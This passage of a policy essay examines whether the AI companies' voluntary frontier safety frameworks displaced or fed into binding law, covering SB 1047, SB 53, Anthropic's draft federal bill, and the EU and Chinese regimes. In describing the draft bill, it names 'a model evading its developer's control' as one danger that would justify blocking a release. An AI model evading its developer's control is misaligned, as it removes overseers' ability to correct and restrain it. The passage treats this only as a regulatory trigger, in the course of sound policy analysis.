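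Later events partly supported both sides. Legislators did use the frameworks, as the defenders had hoped, but the American states largely made them binding as they stood, which Campos had warned against. In Europe, the drafters took up some of the critics' objections. Critics, including Campos and his colleagues, had complained that the frameworks lacked a systematic analysis of risk. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, noted that the second draft of the EU's Code of Practice required a framework with the core elements of the companies' own. The draft also asked companies to describe the chain of events that could lead to each harm and to estimate when their models might reach dangerous levels, with ranges or probabilities where possible. A voluntary framework can therefore give critics something specific to improve, provided that someone other than the company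 writes the revision.

### What the companies asked legislators for

OpenAI's position changed most. On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create a new agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when needed. On 8 May 2025, he told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before companies released powerful models.

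Altman's argument concerned America's lead in AI, and the hearing was about winning the race with China, whereas the displacement account would attribute OpenAI's change of position to the framework it had adopted in the meantime. OpenAI had also never uniformly favoured strict rules. In 2022, before any company had a framework, it lobbied European officials not to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk in themselves, as *Time* reported in June 2023. Its call for licensing may have been sincere, an attempt to shape rules that seemed to be coming, or both.

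The companies differed more clearly over California's SB 1047. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Senator Wiener that the bill would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Google also opposed the bill. Anthropic first offered to support it if the legislature amended it, asking in particular that the state hold developers responsible for catastrophes without policing their safety practices beforehand. After Wiener accepted many of the changes, Dario Amodei told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain.

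Anthropic's request does not fit easily with the stepping-stone account, because the company with the most detailed framework asked the state not to enforce such frameworks until harm had occurred. But Anthropic also accepted a bill that still required developers to write safety protocols. The two positions are consistent if it wanted every developer to have a protocol but did not trust the state to judge one.

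The following March, all three companies advised the White House on its AI Action Plan. OpenAI proposed protecting companies from state AI rules if they voluntarily gave the federal government access to their models. Google also asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic's submission focused on testing, security and energy. In June 2025 Amodei publicly opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which he called too blunt, and suggested a federal transparency requirement.

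OpenAI's proposal is the most direct evidence, in the companies' own words, of an attempt to displace binding rules, because it explicitly offered voluntary cooperation in exchange for fewer of them. However, it offered access for government testers, not its Preparedness Framework. In August 2025 OpenAI made a similar request about SB 53, asking Newsom to treat a company as complying with California's rules if it had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

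Anthropic endorsed SB 53 that September, writing that the bill would formalise practices it and other developers already followed. It warned that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programmes. The stepping-stone account predicts almost exactly this position, but Innes and Sam would equally expect it from a company whose competitors spend less on safety. There is much less public evidence of Google's position on the bill, so it is harder to test any of the accounts against its conduct.

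On 9 September 2026, seven weeks after taking responsibility for the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Someone who thinks the frameworks held back binding rules might take this as a sign that voluntary promises no longer reassured anyone. OpenAI's interests had also changed, since several states had passed laws that a national rule might replace.

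### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic went further in October 2026 and wrote its own bill. Politico reported on 16 October that company representatives had been showing it to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would require developers to test frontier models, be open about the results and have independent evaluators examine them. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances, so in this respect the bill was stricter than the company's own framework.

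The government could block a model's release or use only if all of the following held:

- the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk;
- the risk was of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Evaluators would register with the Department of Commerce. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to suspend the model. The bill would forbid any other department or official to suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

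The thresholds are close to those in the state laws. CSIS found that SB 53 and the later state bills define a catastrophe by about 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Evidently, Anthropic's practice informed the state laws, and its bill in turn borrowed the states' definitions.

The main limit on the power to block is the requirement that a catastrophe be "imminent." If evaluators found that a model would make it much easier for a trained biologist to develop a new pathogen, but nobody was known to be trying, a licensing authority could refuse to approve the model until its safeguards improved. Under Anthropic's bill, the department would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent. The FRONTIER Act in the House also uses an imminence test, but the government would not have to go to court first. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's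 proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

Anthropic had its own reason to want a judge involved, since the Commerce Department's letter in June had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. If the bill's limits also applied to export controls, the department would have needed a court's agreement before forcing the suspension.

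The bill would also override certain state laws, including California's. Anthropic had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", which is consistent with the bill if the bill is strong enough. The bill would add compulsory evaluation and a way to block releases, neither of which SB 53 provides. But it would also limit future legislation by the states, which have passed every American frontier AI law so far. If stricter laws are being displaced here, the cause would be a modest binding law, and the voluntary frameworks would have little to do with it.

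### What lawmakers and officials said

Lawmakers' statements are better evidence than companies' letters because they show lawmakers' own reasons. In California, those reasons favoured legislating. When OpenAI opposed SB 1047, Wiener replied that his bill asked large developers to do what they had already committed to do, to test their models for catastrophic risk. In the opening findings of SB 53, the legislature noted that major developers had voluntarily adopted frameworks as good practice, but found their reporting too inconsistent and insufficient to protect the public and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory.

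These are the clearest signs that frameworks helped to produce a law. They do not prove that California would have done nothing without the frameworks, since Wiener might have written a different bill. They may also be partly tactical, because a legislator who wants votes has a reason to describe a bill as something the industry already does.

British officials' reasons fit each account in turn, as the government first cited voluntary measures as grounds for waiting and later proposed to write them into law. In February 2024 the Conservative government said that voluntary measures were helping to address the risks for the time being, and that binding rules would be needed once people understood the risks better. In November 2024 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, promised legislation to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding. Three months later the *Guardian* reported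 that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to align with the Trump administration.

In Washington, Trump presented the accord of September 2026 as a way for companies to "self-police". CNA describes his administration's AI policy as relying mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. Trump had opposed AI regulation since before he returned to office, so the pledges more likely gave him support for a view he already held than changed his mind. This fits Lyon's account of weak agreements under a government that cannot or will not pass a law better than it fits the idea that pledges displaced binding rules.

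### Europe, China and two older industries

The three companies' frameworks are the same in the European Union and the United States, but the EU passed a binding law and Congress did not. This suggests that the frameworks alone were not enough to satisfy legislators.

The comparison is imperfect because the European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before the first framework. European legislators were already committed to passing something, while Congress would have had to start from nothing. Europe also came close to choosing self-regulation. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, instead of the binding duties that the European Parliament wanted. CSIS confirms that member states were reluctant from the start to impose obligations on frontier developers.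 France and Germany each had a promising national developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. The proposal failed, although the companies did get a code through which they could show compliance.

CSIS attributes the similarity of the resulting rules to "coevolution". The same few companies, academics and campaign groups advised governments on both sides of the Atlantic between late 2023 and 2025. Bengio supported SB 1047 before he worked on the European Code, and the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani helped lead another part of the Code and co-wrote the expert report that shaped SB 53. It is hard to tell who copied whom, because an idea could pass from an academic to a company's framework and to a legislator's bill within a year, or go directly from the academic to the legislator.

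China reversed the order, introducing binding rules before its companies made voluntary safety commitments. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, rules issued in August 2023 require providers of influential public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments only in December 2024. The Chinese rules mainly concern content, discrimination and users' rights, and are not the kind of licence that Anderljung and colleagues discussed. But they show that a government can require approval before release without company frameworks already in place. Zhang and colleagues now recommend that China also require frontier developers to adopt frameworks, to cover catastrophic risks that the existing assessments largely miss.

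Older industries have also combined voluntary and binding rules. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines aviation and nuclear power, where industry bodies have been important in improving safety, and concludes that similar initiatives could help to manage the risks of frontier AI. American nuclear power companies founded their main safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licensed their reactors. Airlines, too, have long run voluntary safety programmes under a regulator that certifies aircraft.

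These cases are evidence that self-regulation and licensing can coexist, and that an industry body need not weaken a regulator. They are poor evidence about whether voluntary schemes displace binding rules in AI, because the regulator in both industries had its powers before the modern industry bodies began work. A voluntary scheme under a strong regulator adds to the law, but frontier AI companies in the United States began with a voluntary scheme and no such regulator, so their scheme could displace binding rules.

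### The missing comparison

Measuring whether the frameworks displaced binding rules would require a comparison case in which the companies had published nothing, and none exists. The three frameworks appeared within eight months of each other and applied wherever the companies worked, so every government that considered frontier AI rules after May 2024 did so with the frameworks already in place. The frameworks may also have been partly a response to the threat of regulation. If so, a simple before-and-after comparison cannot separate their effect on regulation from its effect on them.

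Nobody can say whether Congress would have passed a licensing law without the frameworks, or how long they delayed one, if at all. It is also unclear whether California would have had a frontier AI law in 2025 if the companies had not written the documents that SB 53 made binding. The European case rules out only the strongest claim, that voluntary frameworks are enough to stop a legislature already determined to act.

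The surviving evidence is also lopsided, since the public record would contain more signs of drafting than of displacement even if both had happened equally often. Text copied from a framework appears in a public bill, often with an explanation, but if a legislator decides that a framework makes a bill unnecessary, there may be nothing to find. In the model of Maxwell and colleagues, consumers who are content with voluntary cuts never start a campaign, so successful displacement leaves no failed bill or hostile letter. Companies' internal strategy papers and legislators' private correspondence might correct the balance, but few of them are public.
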